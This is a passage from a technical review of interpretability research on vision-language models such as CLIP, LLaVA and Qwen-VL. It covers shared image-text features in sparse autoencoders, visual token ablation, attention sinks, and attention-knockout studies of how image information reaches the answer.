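In the dog example, suppose the dictionary also has an "image" direction (1, 0) and a "text" direction (−1, 0). The first step selects the "image" direction for the photograph (3, 2) and the "text" direction for the text (−3, 2), each with a dot product of 3. Subtracting the selected component leaves (0, 2) in both cases. The tilted dog direction then has a dot product of 1.96 with both remainders, so the photograph and the text share the dog feature.

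Costa and colleagues trained both kinds of autoencoder on vectors from equal numbers of COCO images and captions. The modality scores of the standard autoencoders clustered at the two extremes, as before, while those of the matching-pursuit autoencoder were spread much more evenly, with many in the middle. The researchers offer the explanation in the dog example as a hypothesis. Since the activations came from the same models, the extreme split can't be a property of CLIP alone. But the scores measure only how much each feature is used for images and for captions, so some features with middle scores could have unrelated meanings in the two.

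In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) compared matching-pursuit autoencoders trained with and without a small reward for using the same features on an image and its caption. They tested six paired encoders. In CLIP, the reward raised the reconstruction error only from 0.141 to 0.163. Shared features contributed about a third as much as single-modality features to matching images with captions without the reward, and about four times as much with it. Two dictionaries that reconstruct the same activations well can therefore give opposite accounts of how the model matches images with captions.

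Dhimoïla and colleagues tested whether the reward itself creates the shared features, using artificial data in which they knew the true features. When the shared concepts had identical directions in both modalities, the reward raised the accuracy of matching learned features to true ones from 0.29 to 0.52. When the directions differed, accuracy was about 0.82 with or without the reward. A weak reward therefore doesn't seem to force unrelated features together. In a generative setting, *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) imposes structure on the visual side of the dictionary and reports features whose meanings agree better across images and text, but such a method needs the same kind of check.

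### One concept in two directions

The dog example assumes that a concept has the same direction in images and text. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Same Concept, Different Directions*. They trained separate dictionaries on image vectors and caption vectors from four paired encoders, matched features that tended to be active on the same image-caption pairs, and compared their directions. Even features with a correlation of at least 0.8 usually pointed in noticeably different directions.

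They repeated the comparison for 65 COCO categories, choosing the feature that best distinguished each category in images and the one that best distinguished it in captions. The average cosine distance between the two directions was 0.511, equivalent to an angle of about 61 degrees. Separately trained dictionaries would differ somewhat anyway, but image-text pairs were further apart than pairs from two image dictionaries or two text dictionaries.

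If this is right, a standard autoencoder has a good reason to split concepts. With enough units, it reconstructs the activations best by giving the image direction and the text direction a unit each. Suppose instead that it had to use a single unit for both, pointing halfway between them. For directions with cosine similarity $\rho$, Lee and colleagues show that the reconstruction error would be

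$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]$$

where $z$ is the strength of the concept. At $\rho = 0.489$, the merged unit would miss about 26 percent of the concept's squared strength.

Lee and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the dictionaries separate and matching their features afterwards. On CLIP, searching with the matched features found the right caption for an image on the first try 16.0 percent of the time, compared with 6.1 percent for one shared dictionary of the same total size. Adding a reward like the one Dhimoïla and colleagues used gave 4.7 percent, with large variation between runs. This comparison isn't quite fair to Dhimoïla and colleagues' method, because Lee and colleagues built their version on a different type of autoencoder.

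The paper also proves that any modality gap implies that at least one concept has different directions in images and text, but the proof assumes that an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts at the same strengths, with nothing else added. The dog example doesn't meet this assumption, because each modality adds its own constant, which creates a large gap even though there is only one dog direction. The measured angles are better evidence than the proof. Each of the separate dictionaries had its own offset terms, which could absorb such a constant, so the constant probably doesn't account for all of the 61 degrees.

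These results conflict less than they seem to. Two directions 61 degrees apart share a component halfway between them and differ in the rest. One shared feature could represent about 74 percent of the squared strength, and image-only and text-only features could represent the remainder. It is partly a matter of description whether this is one concept with some modality-specific detail or two related concepts. But the angle does show that CLIP doesn't represent a dog in a photograph in exactly the same way as a dog in a caption.

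### Generative models

In a generative model, the amount of sharing can change from layer to layer. *Line of Sight* trained dictionaries of about 32,000 features at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of LLaVA-NeXT, using 1.2 million images with captions and a mix of visual and text tokens. For random features from each layer, human raters described what activated the feature in images and, separately, in text, then decided whether the descriptions matched. The share of features with matching descriptions rose with depth. This tests shared meaning better than a modality score does, because a feature that activated on skies in images and weddings in text would fail.

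The raters found the same rise for individual neurons, so it isn't only a product of sparse autoencoders. Batra and colleagues found a compatible result in other models. When they continued training text dictionaries on visual tokens, the feature directions rotated most in the early layers. They attribute this to the connector's output being unlike text.

The low level of sharing in early layers is harder to interpret. The dictionaries in *Line of Sight* used an average of only about five features per token, so even a small advantage for one modality could strongly affect which features were active. In early layers, the activation vectors of visual tokens are probably much longer than those of text tokens, as they are in LLaVA-1.5. A mismatch between layers could also matter, as it might for the Gemma Scope dictionaries, because each dictionary covers only one layer.

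The high level of sharing that the raters found at visual positions in late layers may matter less than sharing in earlier layers, because LLaVA-NeXT seems to have extracted most of the information it uses from the visual tokens by layer 12. The late-layer sharing may be a side effect of running visual tokens through layers that learned to process text.

An experiment on LLaVA-1.5 found a large overlap, but it measured the image features while the model was responding. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary on the model's middle layers while it captioned ImageNet pictures. They asked LLaVA to define a concept without any image, as in "What is a clock?", and recorded the active features. Then they gave it a picture of a clock, asked for a description without naming the class in the request, and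 recorded the active features again. For nearly all the classes they examined, many of the most active 1 percent of features were the same in both cases.

Both recordings include LLaVA writing about a clock, so the comparison is between text and text. The overlap suggests that once information from the picture reaches the answer, the model represents it much as it would if the topic had come from a written question. It doesn't show that the visual tokens had the shared features. Some of the overlap may also be unrelated to clocks, since any two descriptive answers share features for grammar and style. Comparing the definition of a clock with the description of a dog would show how much of the overlap is unrelated. Olson and colleagues call the result qualitative and say it needs further validation.

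### Telling the explanations apart

When a dictionary contains separate image and text features for a concept, there are several possible reasons, and they predict different results.

| Explanation | Subtract each modality's average | Use another dictionary method | Edit an image along a text direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate representations | Split remains | Split remains | No better than a random edit |
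| One direction plus a constant offset | Split mostly disappears | Methods that remove the offset first find sharing | Changes the concept |
| Partly overlapping directions | Split shrinks | Depends on how much the method favors sharing | Works, but less well than an image direction |
| Effect of the sparsity step | May remain if lengths differ | Changes with the threshold | Changes the concept |

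More than one can be true of the same feature. In the dog example, the split needed both an offset and a threshold.

The easiest test is to subtract the averages. Dhimoïla and colleagues tried a version of this on paired encoders, moving the image vectors and the text vectors to a common center. They then measured each vector's distance to its tenth-nearest image. Captions remained much further from the images than other images were, and the shift made the encoders worse at matching pictures with captions. Removing the single-modality features brought the two distributions together and harmed matching much less. A constant offset is therefore only part of the gap in these models. However, they moved the vectors after training, so training a new dictionary on centered vectors would show more directly whether the offset causes features to split.

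The comparisons of dictionary methods on the same activations make it very unlikely that CLIP's image and text features are completely separate. They can't show how much is shared, because the result depends on the method. *Line of Sight* used only one type of autoencoder. Repeating its study of LLaVA-NeXT with matching pursuit, on vectors scaled to equal length, would help separate the effects of depth from those of the method.

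Interventions that cross from one modality to the other give the most direct evidence. Yan and colleagues removed features from CLIP's vectors and measured how strongly the result still matched the gender of the person in the picture or caption. For pictures, removing image-dominant features lowered the probability of the original label from 0.834 to 0.785, while removing text-dominant ones lowered it only to 0.828. For captions, removing text-dominant features lowered it from 0.709 to 0.639, and removing image-dominant ones had no effect. The way they chose the features nearly guarantees this last result, because removing a feature that is rarely active on captions can't change a caption's vector much.

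Dhimoïla and colleagues took the vector for a picture and added the vector for a text describing a change. For example, adding "is not red but blue" to a ruby should give a sapphire. Adding the whole text vector produced something unlike any real image vector. Adding only the part made of shared features gave a result closer to real image vectors in all six encoders, and it worked about as well for finding the target picture. So in paired encoders, some text directions have the intended meaning when applied to images.

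Results for generative models are mixed. In *Line of Sight*, text-derived directions failed to steer visual tokens in LLaVA-NeXT, as we would expect if images and text had separate representations. But Feucht and colleagues steered visual tokens in Qwen3-VL-2B with directions read by its text-transcribing heads. The two experiments used different models and different kinds of directions. *Line of Sight* took its directions either from the output matrix or from text at the same layer as the visual tokens it edited. If early visual tokens resemble text from later layers, as LatentLens found, these may have been the wrong text directions. One test would be to take the "pizza" and "chicken" directions from text at layer 8 or 16, add them to visual tokens near the input, and compare the effect with that of an image-derived direction and a random one of the same length.

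## Removing visual tokens to see which ones matter

Token ablation replaces whole visual tokens with an uninformative one to test whether the model can still answer, whereas steering changes only one direction in a token. Ablation needs no dictionary, probe or lens. It can show which parts of the input an answer depends on, but not whether the model represents those parts the same way it represents words.

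### How token ablation works

Neo and colleagues used ablation to find out where LLaVA-1.5 gets its information about an object. The information could be in the visual tokens over the object, or it could be elsewhere, because the vision encoder mixes information between patches. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a set $S$ of visual tokens, such as those over a dog.
2. Replace each of them with an average visual token $\bar{p}$ before the first layer of the language model. If $p_i$ is the original visual token and $m_i$ is 1 for tokens in $S$ and 0 for all others, the new token is

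$$p_i' = (1 - m_i)\,p_i + m_i\,\bar{p}$$

3. Ask the same question about the original and the altered input.
4. Among the questions the model first answered correctly, count the share it now gets wrong.

The average came from all the visual tokens of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Zero vectors would be simpler, but they are very unlike anything the connector produces, since visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 have an average length of about 40. With zeros, a wrong answer might mean only that the strange input confused the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) adds that replacing a value with its average deletes only the information that varies between inputs. Here, the average keeps what visual tokens have in common and removes what is specific to the dog.

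Models can also guess objects from context, such as a mouse beside a keyboard. Neo and colleagues therefore made a second version of each image with the target object hidden under noise. They kept an image only if the model identified the object in the original but not in the noisy version. They also used only simple images with one small target and fewer than four annotated objects, which left 4,318 images from COCO. The results therefore apply to objects that the model can't identify from context alone. In ordinary photographs, where context is often enough, the same ablation would probably cause fewer wrong answers.

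Because the replacement happens before the first layer, it can't show when the model reads a token. Attention knockout can test that.

### Object tokens compared with other tokens

Neo and colleagues asked the model to describe the image and checked whether the description named the object. They also asked it whether the object was in the image and, for 100 hand-picked images, asked open questions such as "What is on the bed?"

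The experiment compared ablating the object's tokens with ablating random tokens and ablating the tokens ranked highest by integrated gradients. This gradient method estimates how much each token contributed to the answer "Yes" when the model was asked whether the object is present. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that became wrong after each ablation.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Descriptions | Yes-or-no answers | Open answers |
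|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 12.6 | 33 | 15 | 33 |
| Object and immediate neighbors | 33.4 | 72 | 51 | 87 |
| Object and two rings of neighbors | 60 | 77 | 64 | 92 |
| Highest gradients | 20 | 33 | 21 | 18 |
| Highest gradients | 40 | 49 | 36 | 50 |
| Highest gradients | 100 | 77 | 51 | 84 |
| Random | 40 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 250 | 24 | 0 | 17 |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

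A higher number means a larger effect. (The caption in the paper is confusing on this point, because it describes a lower percentage as a greater impact although the columns give decreases.)

Replacing the 33 tokens on and around the object did about as much damage as replacing 100 tokens with high gradients. Replacing 250 of the 576 tokens at random didn't make any yes-or-no answers wrong. Information about a small object is therefore concentrated near the object's position. The gradient method was at a disadvantage on the descriptions and open questions because it ranked tokens by their effect on a different question, but it also did worse on the yes-or-no question.

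The main percentages for descriptions and yes-or-no answers match whole numbers out of 39, and those for open answers match whole numbers out of 90, so the samples were probably much smaller than 4,318. With 28 of 39 descriptions spoiled, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 83 percent. The results for a second model, LLaVA-Phi, are more convincing. Its percentages fit a sample of 488, and replacing the object's tokens and their immediate neighbors spoiled 86 percent of yes-or-no answers, while replacing 40 high-gradient tokens spoiled 27 percent.

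Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) got the same result in a larger repeat, *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, using 2,248 objects in 1,720 photographs. To exclude guesses, they erased each object and filled in the background instead of covering it with noise. They then asked the models to list everything in the original picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B named the target object 58.1 percent of the time, but only 19.4 percent when they replaced the object's tokens, about 8 percent of the total. Replacing the same number of high-gradient tokens lowered accuracy to 44.0 percent, and replacing the same number of random tokens lowered it to 56.6 percent. In InternVL3.5-8B, replacing the object's tokens lowered accuracy from 83.3 to 33.2 percent.

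The contrast also appears in video. *CircuitProbe* (2025) reports that replacing 573 object tokens cut one video model's accuracy on open questions by 92.6 percent, while replacing 900 random tokens cut it by 10.7 percent.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also shuffled all of an image's tokens without replacing any. LLaVA-1.5-7B then named the target slightly more often, 62.4 percent of the time, but its accuracy at drawing a box around the target fell from 35.3 to 1.9 percent. The model seems to need the content of an object's tokens, but not their arrangement, to name the object.

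### Sink, dead and alive tokens

Some vision encoders produce a few background tokens with unusually long vectors. Researchers call these register tokens and have suggested that they store information about the whole image. Neo and colleagues replaced every token in LLaVA-1.5 whose vector length was more than two standard deviations from the average, about three per image. The model's answers barely changed, which suggests that it does not rely mainly on these tokens.

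Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* that LLaVA-1.5 can do without many more of its visual tokens. They grouped the connector's output tokens that had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, then compared the groups' centers across images. They identified three kinds of token this way.

| Kind | How to recognize it | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sink | Very long vector in the vision encoder, or extreme values in certain dimensions of the language model | Roughly 10% |
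| Dead | In the largest group of similar tokens, which is nearly the same in every image and far from word embeddings | About 30% |
| Alive | All the others, which lie closer to word embeddings | About 60% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that the sink and dead tokens, about 40 percent of the total, carry no image-specific content. To test this, they deleted each group from the input instead of replacing it with averages. The scores below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

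| Tokens deleted | General questions | Reading | Locating described objects | Resisting false objects and illusions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| All sink tokens | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| All dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| As many alive tokens as there are dead ones | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

Deleting the dead tokens did not lower any scores on these tests and helped the model locate objects, whereas deleting the same number of alive tokens lowered every score.

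The deletions are better evidence than the similarity, because two tokens can have a very high cosine similarity and still differ in content, as the hub-neighbor example showed. Comparing group centers also averages away differences between individual tokens. But even the deletions show only that the model doesn't need these tokens for the tests, since the tokens could still contain information that others duplicate.

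The 40 percent figure also shouldn't be applied to newer models. Fan and colleagues found no such repetitive groups in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL.

Studies disagree about whether the long tokens from the vision encoder carry information about the image. Fan and colleagues found that the tokens' centers had a cosine similarity above 0.99 across 1,000 images, and took them to be empty placeholders. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, studied the three to five longest tokens per image in the same model and found that they summarize the scene. In 300 photographs of cats, these tokens decoded mostly to words connected with cats. The model did well on questions about the overall content of simple images when these tokens were its only visual input. It did better on questions about details when they were left out.

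The ablation results are compatible. A few tokens may be enough to tell the model that a picture shows a cat without being necessary, because many other tokens also contain that information. The claims about what the tokens contain are harder to reconcile, but they could both be true despite a high cosine similarity. Two vectors of length 100 with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are still about 14 units apart, and that difference could encode the summary.

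### Visual attention sinks

An attention map colors each part of an image by how much attention it receives from the text positions. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that certain patches in LLaVA-1.5-7B, mostly in the background, attracted a lot of attention whether the word was "knife" or "cup". They call these patches visual attention sinks. The sinks are a serious problem for reading attention maps as a record of what the model used, as people often do.

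They identified the sinks by computing, for each activation $x$,

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in D_{\text{sink}}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}}$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions, 4,096 here, and $D_{\text{sink}}$ contains just two of them, numbers 1415 and 2533. The ratio compares one number with the typical size of all the numbers in the vector. A token counts as a sink if the ratio is at least 20, which means that a single number supplies about a tenth of the vector's squared length. The marker that opens the text input has extreme values in the same two dimensions and also attracts a lot of attention.

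When Kang and colleagues blocked text tokens from attending to the visual sinks, performance barely changed. Blocking the same number of random visual tokens lowered it significantly. This is because a token contributes its value vector multiplied by its attention weight, and a sink's value vector is tiny. If a sink has a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.01, it adds a vector of length 0.006. A token over the cup with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 1 adds a vector of length 0.05, about eight times as long, even though the token looks faint on the attention map. A head's attention weights must add up to one even when no token is useful to it, and placing most of that weight on a token with a tiny value vector adds little to the head's output.

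In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) looked for sinks in ten newer models. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and received at least 100 times an even share of the attention within the image. Sinks received about a quarter or more of that attention in seven models, and 66 percent in Qwen3-VL-8B. The language model has a large influence on this share: InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same vision encoder but different language models, and sinks received 2 percent in the first and 24 percent in the second.

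In the affected models other than Gemma 4, the sinks' keys pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the key of the text position that attracts the most attention. The median cosine similarity was at least 0.95 after subtracting the average image key. Images and text therefore share a direction here, but it relates to where attention goes rather than to the content of the picture.

The researchers then removed this pull while leaving the values alone. For a sink's key $k$, they computed

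$$k' = k - (k \cdot u - m)\,u$$

where $u$ is the direction of the text position's key and $m$ is the median of $k \cdot u$ over the image's tokens. In InternVL3.5-8B, the most-attended image token was never on the queried object before the edit and was on it in 72 percent of cases afterwards. Yet 94 percent of the answers stayed the same. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the figure rose from 0 to 47 percent, and 99 percent of the answers stayed the same. A model can therefore give nearly the same answers with two very different attention maps.

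The Gemma 4 models are an exception. Most of their layers can attend only a limited distance back, so the question's tokens can't attend to the usual text sink there, and a few image tokens act as sinks instead. These tokens have values of ordinary size, and the models read them. The same edit changed 15 percent of Gemma-4-12B's answers, so it isn't safe to assume sinks are irrelevant in every model.

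### Testing attention maps by deletion

A simple way to check an attention map is to delete the region it highlights and see whether the answer changes. *AnswerMap* (2026) did this with Qwen3-VL-4B by turning the most-attended eighth of each image gray. On questions about text in photographs, this changed 18.8 percent of the correct answers, compared with 8.2 percent for a random region of the same size. On more general questions, it changed 3.0 percent, less than the 4.5 percent for a random region.

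The study's own maps did much better. The researchers made them by showing the model horizontal and vertical strips of the image one at a time and asking whether each contained what the question was about. Deleting the regions found this way changed 53.4 and 22.4 percent of the answers, which shows that the images had important regions that the attention maps mostly missed.

Other attention maps have passed such a test. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) trained a separate module to find relevant regions. Masking the regions the module attended to lowered accuracy from 83.8 to 36.5 percent, while random masking lowered it only to 77.7 percent. The choice of layer also matters because, according to *SAGE* (2026), early and final layers attend to nearly the same regions whatever the prompt, while the regions that middle layers attend to change with it.

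Even an accurate map may not show whether the model's answer is right. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, found practically no correlation (0.001) between how concentrated a model's attention was and whether it answered correctly. Masking the top 30 percent of patches still lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points, so the models needed information from those regions. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that models often attend to the right evidence but still answer wrongly.

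### When information is in several places

In Neo and colleagues' experiment, removing the tokens immediately around the object as well as the object's own raised the share of spoiled descriptions from 33 to 72 percent. The encoder may have copied information about the object into those neighbors, or the object's outline may not have matched the patches exactly. Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced every token that the object touched by even one pixel, plus two rings of neighbors, and LLaVA-1.5-7B still named 10.6 percent of the objects. Their filter makes lucky guesses unlikely, so some of the information had probably spread beyond those rings.

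A token over an object can also contain information from the object's surroundings. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model called a digit green because the area around it was green. The model still called the digit green after they recolored it blue, but the answer changed when they recolored the surroundings.

Important tokens can look unimportant if other tokens carry the same information. InternVL3.5 receives each image as a small overview and, for larger images, as several close-ups too. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced an object's tokens only in the overview, the model's accuracy at naming the object fell by 9.5 points. It fell by 6.6 points when they replaced the tokens only in the close-ups, and by 50.1 when they replaced them in both. Testing only one view would have suggested that the object's tokens hardly mattered. A large drop is therefore good evidence that the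 model depends on the replaced tokens, but they may still contain useful information when the drop is small.

### What the replacement leaves behind

An average visual token can itself be unusual. The vectors (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have length 5, but their average, (3, 0), has length 3. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of text models, therefore calls it more principled to substitute activations from another real input. For an image, these could come from the same positions in a copy of the photograph with the object erased.

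Replacing all the tokens over a dog with the same vector also creates a dog-shaped uniform area in the model's input. Randomly chosen tokens are scattered over the picture, so replacing them creates no such area, and the random control doesn't measure how much harm the uniform area itself does. Replacing an area of the same shape elsewhere in the picture would be a fairer comparison.

### Beyond naming one object

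Results on naming objects may not carry over to spatial relations. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, tested this on 614 photographs of pairs of objects. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to draw a box around one object and, separately, to choose its position relative to the other from four options. Replacing the first object's tokens lowered the box score from 84.5 to 19.6 percent, but relation accuracy only from 96.1 to 94.8 percent. Also replacing a ring of neighboring tokens lowered relation accuracy to 89.7 percent.

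The researchers conclude that the model judges relations from the rough layout and doesn't need exact boundaries. The hole could also explain the result, because an area of identical tokens to the left of a chair still shows that something was there. The model might also guess from the composition of the photograph. The filter required the model to miss the object once it had been erased, but the model might still get the relation right. Asking the relation question about the photographs with the object erased would help separate these explanations. LLaVA-1.5-7B's relation score barely changed either, but this is weak evidence because the score started at 24.8 percent and guessing would give 25.

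Reading seems more sensitive to lost tokens than general questions. Deleting alive tokens lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores by 2.6 points on reading and 1.5 on general questions, although its reading score was much lower to begin with. Counting needs a different test. If a picture shows five dogs and a researcher replaces the tokens for one of them, a model that counts correctly should now answer "four". The usual scoring would mark this as wrong, so the researcher has to compare the answer with the count expected after the ablation.

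## Blocking attention to trace how image information reaches the answer

Token ablation can show that an answer depends on the visual tokens over a dog, but not which later positions attend to those tokens, or at which layers. The last position of the prompt, where the model produces the first word of its answer, could attend to them directly, or the words of the question could attend to them first and pass the information on. Attention knockout tests these routes by blocking attention from chosen positions to others, while leaving every token in place.

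The route image information takes to the answer matters for comparing images and words. If the question's positions take in the image content, the model can do the remaining processing at text positions. But if the last position attends directly to the visual tokens, their content has to be usable in the form it has at those tokens.

### How attention knockout works

Researchers took the method from work on text-only models. It has six steps.

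1. Choose the source positions $S$ and the target positions $T$. To test whether the question reads the image, $S$ is all the visual tokens and $T$ is the question's tokens.
2. Choose a window of layers, for example nine in a row.
3. In every attention head in the window, extend the causal mask so that targets can't read sources:

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } j > i, \text{ or if } i \in T \text{ and } j \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

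4. Run the same image and question again.
5. Compare the new probability $p_2$ of the original answer word with its old probability $p_1$:

$$\text{relative change} = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1} \times 100$$

6. Move the window by one layer and repeat.

If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.32, the relative change is −0.48/0.80, or −60 percent. A fall from 0.10 to 0.04 gives the same figure. The relative change also doesn't show whether the model would answer differently, since a word with a probability of 0.32 may still be the most likely. *Map the Flow* (2025) uses the same mask and measure on models that answer questions about videos.

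### Through the question in LLaVA-1.5

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, blocked attention in nine-layer windows in LLaVA-1.5-13b, which has 40 layers. They used six types of question about photographs. Three types offered a choice, such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" The others asked where an object was, what two objects had in common, or whether either of two kinds of thing was present. Each type had about 920 questions on average, and the model answered more than 95 percent of them correctly.

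| Positions blocked | From reading | Where the loss occurred | Fall in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Image | Layers 0–4 | About 60% on average |
| Question | Image | Around layer 10 | About 21% for four types, less for two |
| Last position | Question | Middle layers | Up to about 30% for choices like wood or metal |
| Last position | Image | Nowhere clearly | Negligible, apart from a slight fall for locations |

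To find out which visual tokens supplied information to the question tokens, Zhang and colleagues separated the ones covering the objects the question asked about from all the others. Blocking attention to the others caused most of the first loss, and blocking attention to the objects caused most of the second. They conclude that the question tokens first receive general information about the image and then the relevant details. The last position receives the resulting information from the question tokens in the middle layers.

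The evidence is stronger for the second stage than for the first. The rest of the picture usually has more tokens than the objects, so blocking it removes more of the input, which alone could make the first loss larger. This difference in token count can't explain why the objects matter more around layer 10. The first loss was also much smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In a LLaVA-NeXT model built on Llama 3, the two losses looked like a single loss, although the shift from the rest of the picture to the objects was still visible.

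Within the question, image information tends to collect in words near the end. In the door example, blocking the last position from attending to the correct option lowered the answer's probability, while blocking it from attending to the wrong option raised it. The correct option mattered much less in questions like "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", where the options come before "bed" and the causal mask prevents them from attending to the whole question.

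Zhang and colleagues also deleted all the visual tokens from the last 20 layers of LLaVA-1.6-13B. Accuracy didn't drop, and the model ran about 40 percent faster. By that depth, the text positions evidently already held the image information required for these tests.

### Direct reading and whole descriptions

Neo and colleagues found a more direct route in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used their 100 open questions about objects and started the model's answer with "It is a". They then blocked attention from the last position, either to the object's tokens and their immediate neighbors or to all the other visual tokens. In the table, 1 means that blocking had no effect and 0 means that it made every answer wrong.

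| Tokens blocked | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and neighbors | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| All other visual tokens | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The last position therefore seems to read the object's tokens directly in the middle to late layers. Neo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in LLaVA-Phi-3. But performance was still 0.67 when they blocked attention to the object's tokens at every layer, so the model could usually get the information another way.

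Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, studied longer answers. They asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photographs and had GPT-4 compare the objects mentioned with and without blocking. Their F1 score combines the share of objects in the normal description that remained after blocking with the share of objects in the blocked description that were also in the normal one. It reaches only about 0.8 even when blocking has almost no effect, because GPT-4 doesn't match the objects perfectly.

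When the answer's tokens couldn't attend to the image at any layer, they could get image information only through the query, "describe the image", and the score was 0.4. For a photograph of a black cat in a sink, the model still described the cat and the sink but omitted the faucet and the toothpaste. It also described an officer's white cap as black. So the query's positions held the gist of a picture but few of its details.

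In the opposite test, Kaduri and colleagues let the answer's tokens attend to the image but blocked the query's tokens from doing so, and the score fell to zero. In their examples, the model wrote that it couldn't describe images or repeated "I'm sorry". This may mean that the query's positions normally carry a signal that an image is present. If so, the score of zero doesn't show that information about every object in a description has to pass through the query.

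In a second experiment, Kaduri and colleagues measured more directly how much image information the query held. They kept the query's activations after the model had processed an image, discarded the visual tokens and asked new yes-or-no questions. The model was right 61.0 percent of the time, compared with 84.8 percent with the full image and 50 percent for guessing. It did best on questions about scenes and artworks, at about 73 percent, and no better than guessing on colors. When they also kept the 5 percent of visual tokens that had received the most attention, the average rose to 81.5 percent.

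### The last visual tokens

Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, proposed that a small, fixed group of visual tokens passes on the image information. They asked LLaVA factual questions such as "Which city is this building located in?" and measured how much each visual token $j$ contributed to the last token $i$ of the phrase "this building". The contribution is a vector:

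$$c_{ij} = \sum_a A_{ij}^{(a)}\, W_O^{(a)} W_V^{(a)} h_j$$

Here $A_{ij}^{(a)}$ is the attention weight in head $a$, and the two matrices turn the activation $h_j$ into what the head adds at position $i$. For LLaVA's attention sinks, this contribution stays small even though the attention weight is large.

The contributions were largest in the first attention layer, and they came mostly from visual tokens 540 to 576. In LLaVA's row-by-row order, these cover the bottom row of the picture and about half of the row above. Basu and colleagues hypothesize that these tokens summarize the image information relevant to the question.

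Neo and colleagues tested whether the language model gathers a summary in the bottom row of the image. They blocked that row from reading the rest of the image, which should have prevented any such summary. Performance stayed at 1.00 in every window of layers and when they blocked all layers.

That is good evidence that the language model doesn't need to build a summary in the bottom row to name objects, but it doesn't test whether the vision encoder has already put one there. Basu and colleagues found the largest contributions at the first attention layer, where the question tokens attend to visual tokens that the language model hasn't changed yet. Any summary in those visual tokens must have come from the encoder, and it couldn't be specific to the question because the encoder doesn't receive the question. Blocking attention from "this building" to the last 37 visual tokens, and then to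 another 37, would test the claim more directly.

A few tokens can plausibly hold a lot of image information. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026) found three visual positions whose activations were especially good for classifying images. The heads that moved the information into text favored the same positions on three tasks, although some of their attention went to the object itself.

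### Why the results differ

| Study | Model | Task | Positions blocked from the image | Layers blocked at once | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13b | Short questions, half with options | Question, or last position | 9 | Probability of the answer |
| Neo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Naming an object | Last position | About 10, or all | Correct answers kept |
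| Kaduri and colleagues | InternVL2-76B | Describing a picture | Query, or all answer tokens | All, or all from a chosen layer | Objects kept |

Differences in task probably explain most of the disagreement. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) compared several tasks in Qwen3-VL-4B. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, to put information from a different picture into the question's positions. The answer could then match either that picture or the one the model was processing.

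When the model named objects in photographs, 96.7 percent of its answers followed the picture it was processing. When it gave the position of one object relative to another, 91.4 percent followed the information in the question. When it said where a single object was, all of its answers followed the picture for images of one colored shape, but 89.9 percent followed the information in the question for photographs. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the model first has to find the object in a crowded scene, and that it does this at the question's positions.

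The question's format also mattered. When the question listed possible answers, the question's positions influenced the answer even for naming objects, while rewording the question without options made little difference. This fits the earlier studies. Neo and colleagues found direct reading when they asked for objects without giving options. Half of Zhang and colleagues' question types listed options, and the only type with a noticeable direct route asked for a location without listing any.

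Salazar and colleagues replicated their main findings in larger Qwen3-VL models, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the choice of model is a less likely explanation. But models differ in when their text positions take in image information. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) found that this happens in LLaVA while the model is still processing the visual tokens. In the newer LLaVA-OneVision, blocking attention from the text to the image in layers 6 to 12 had no effect, although removing the visual tokens there did great damage. These layers seem to process the image before the text takes in information from it. These results don't show what happens in Gemma 3, where the visual tokens of an image can all attend to each other.

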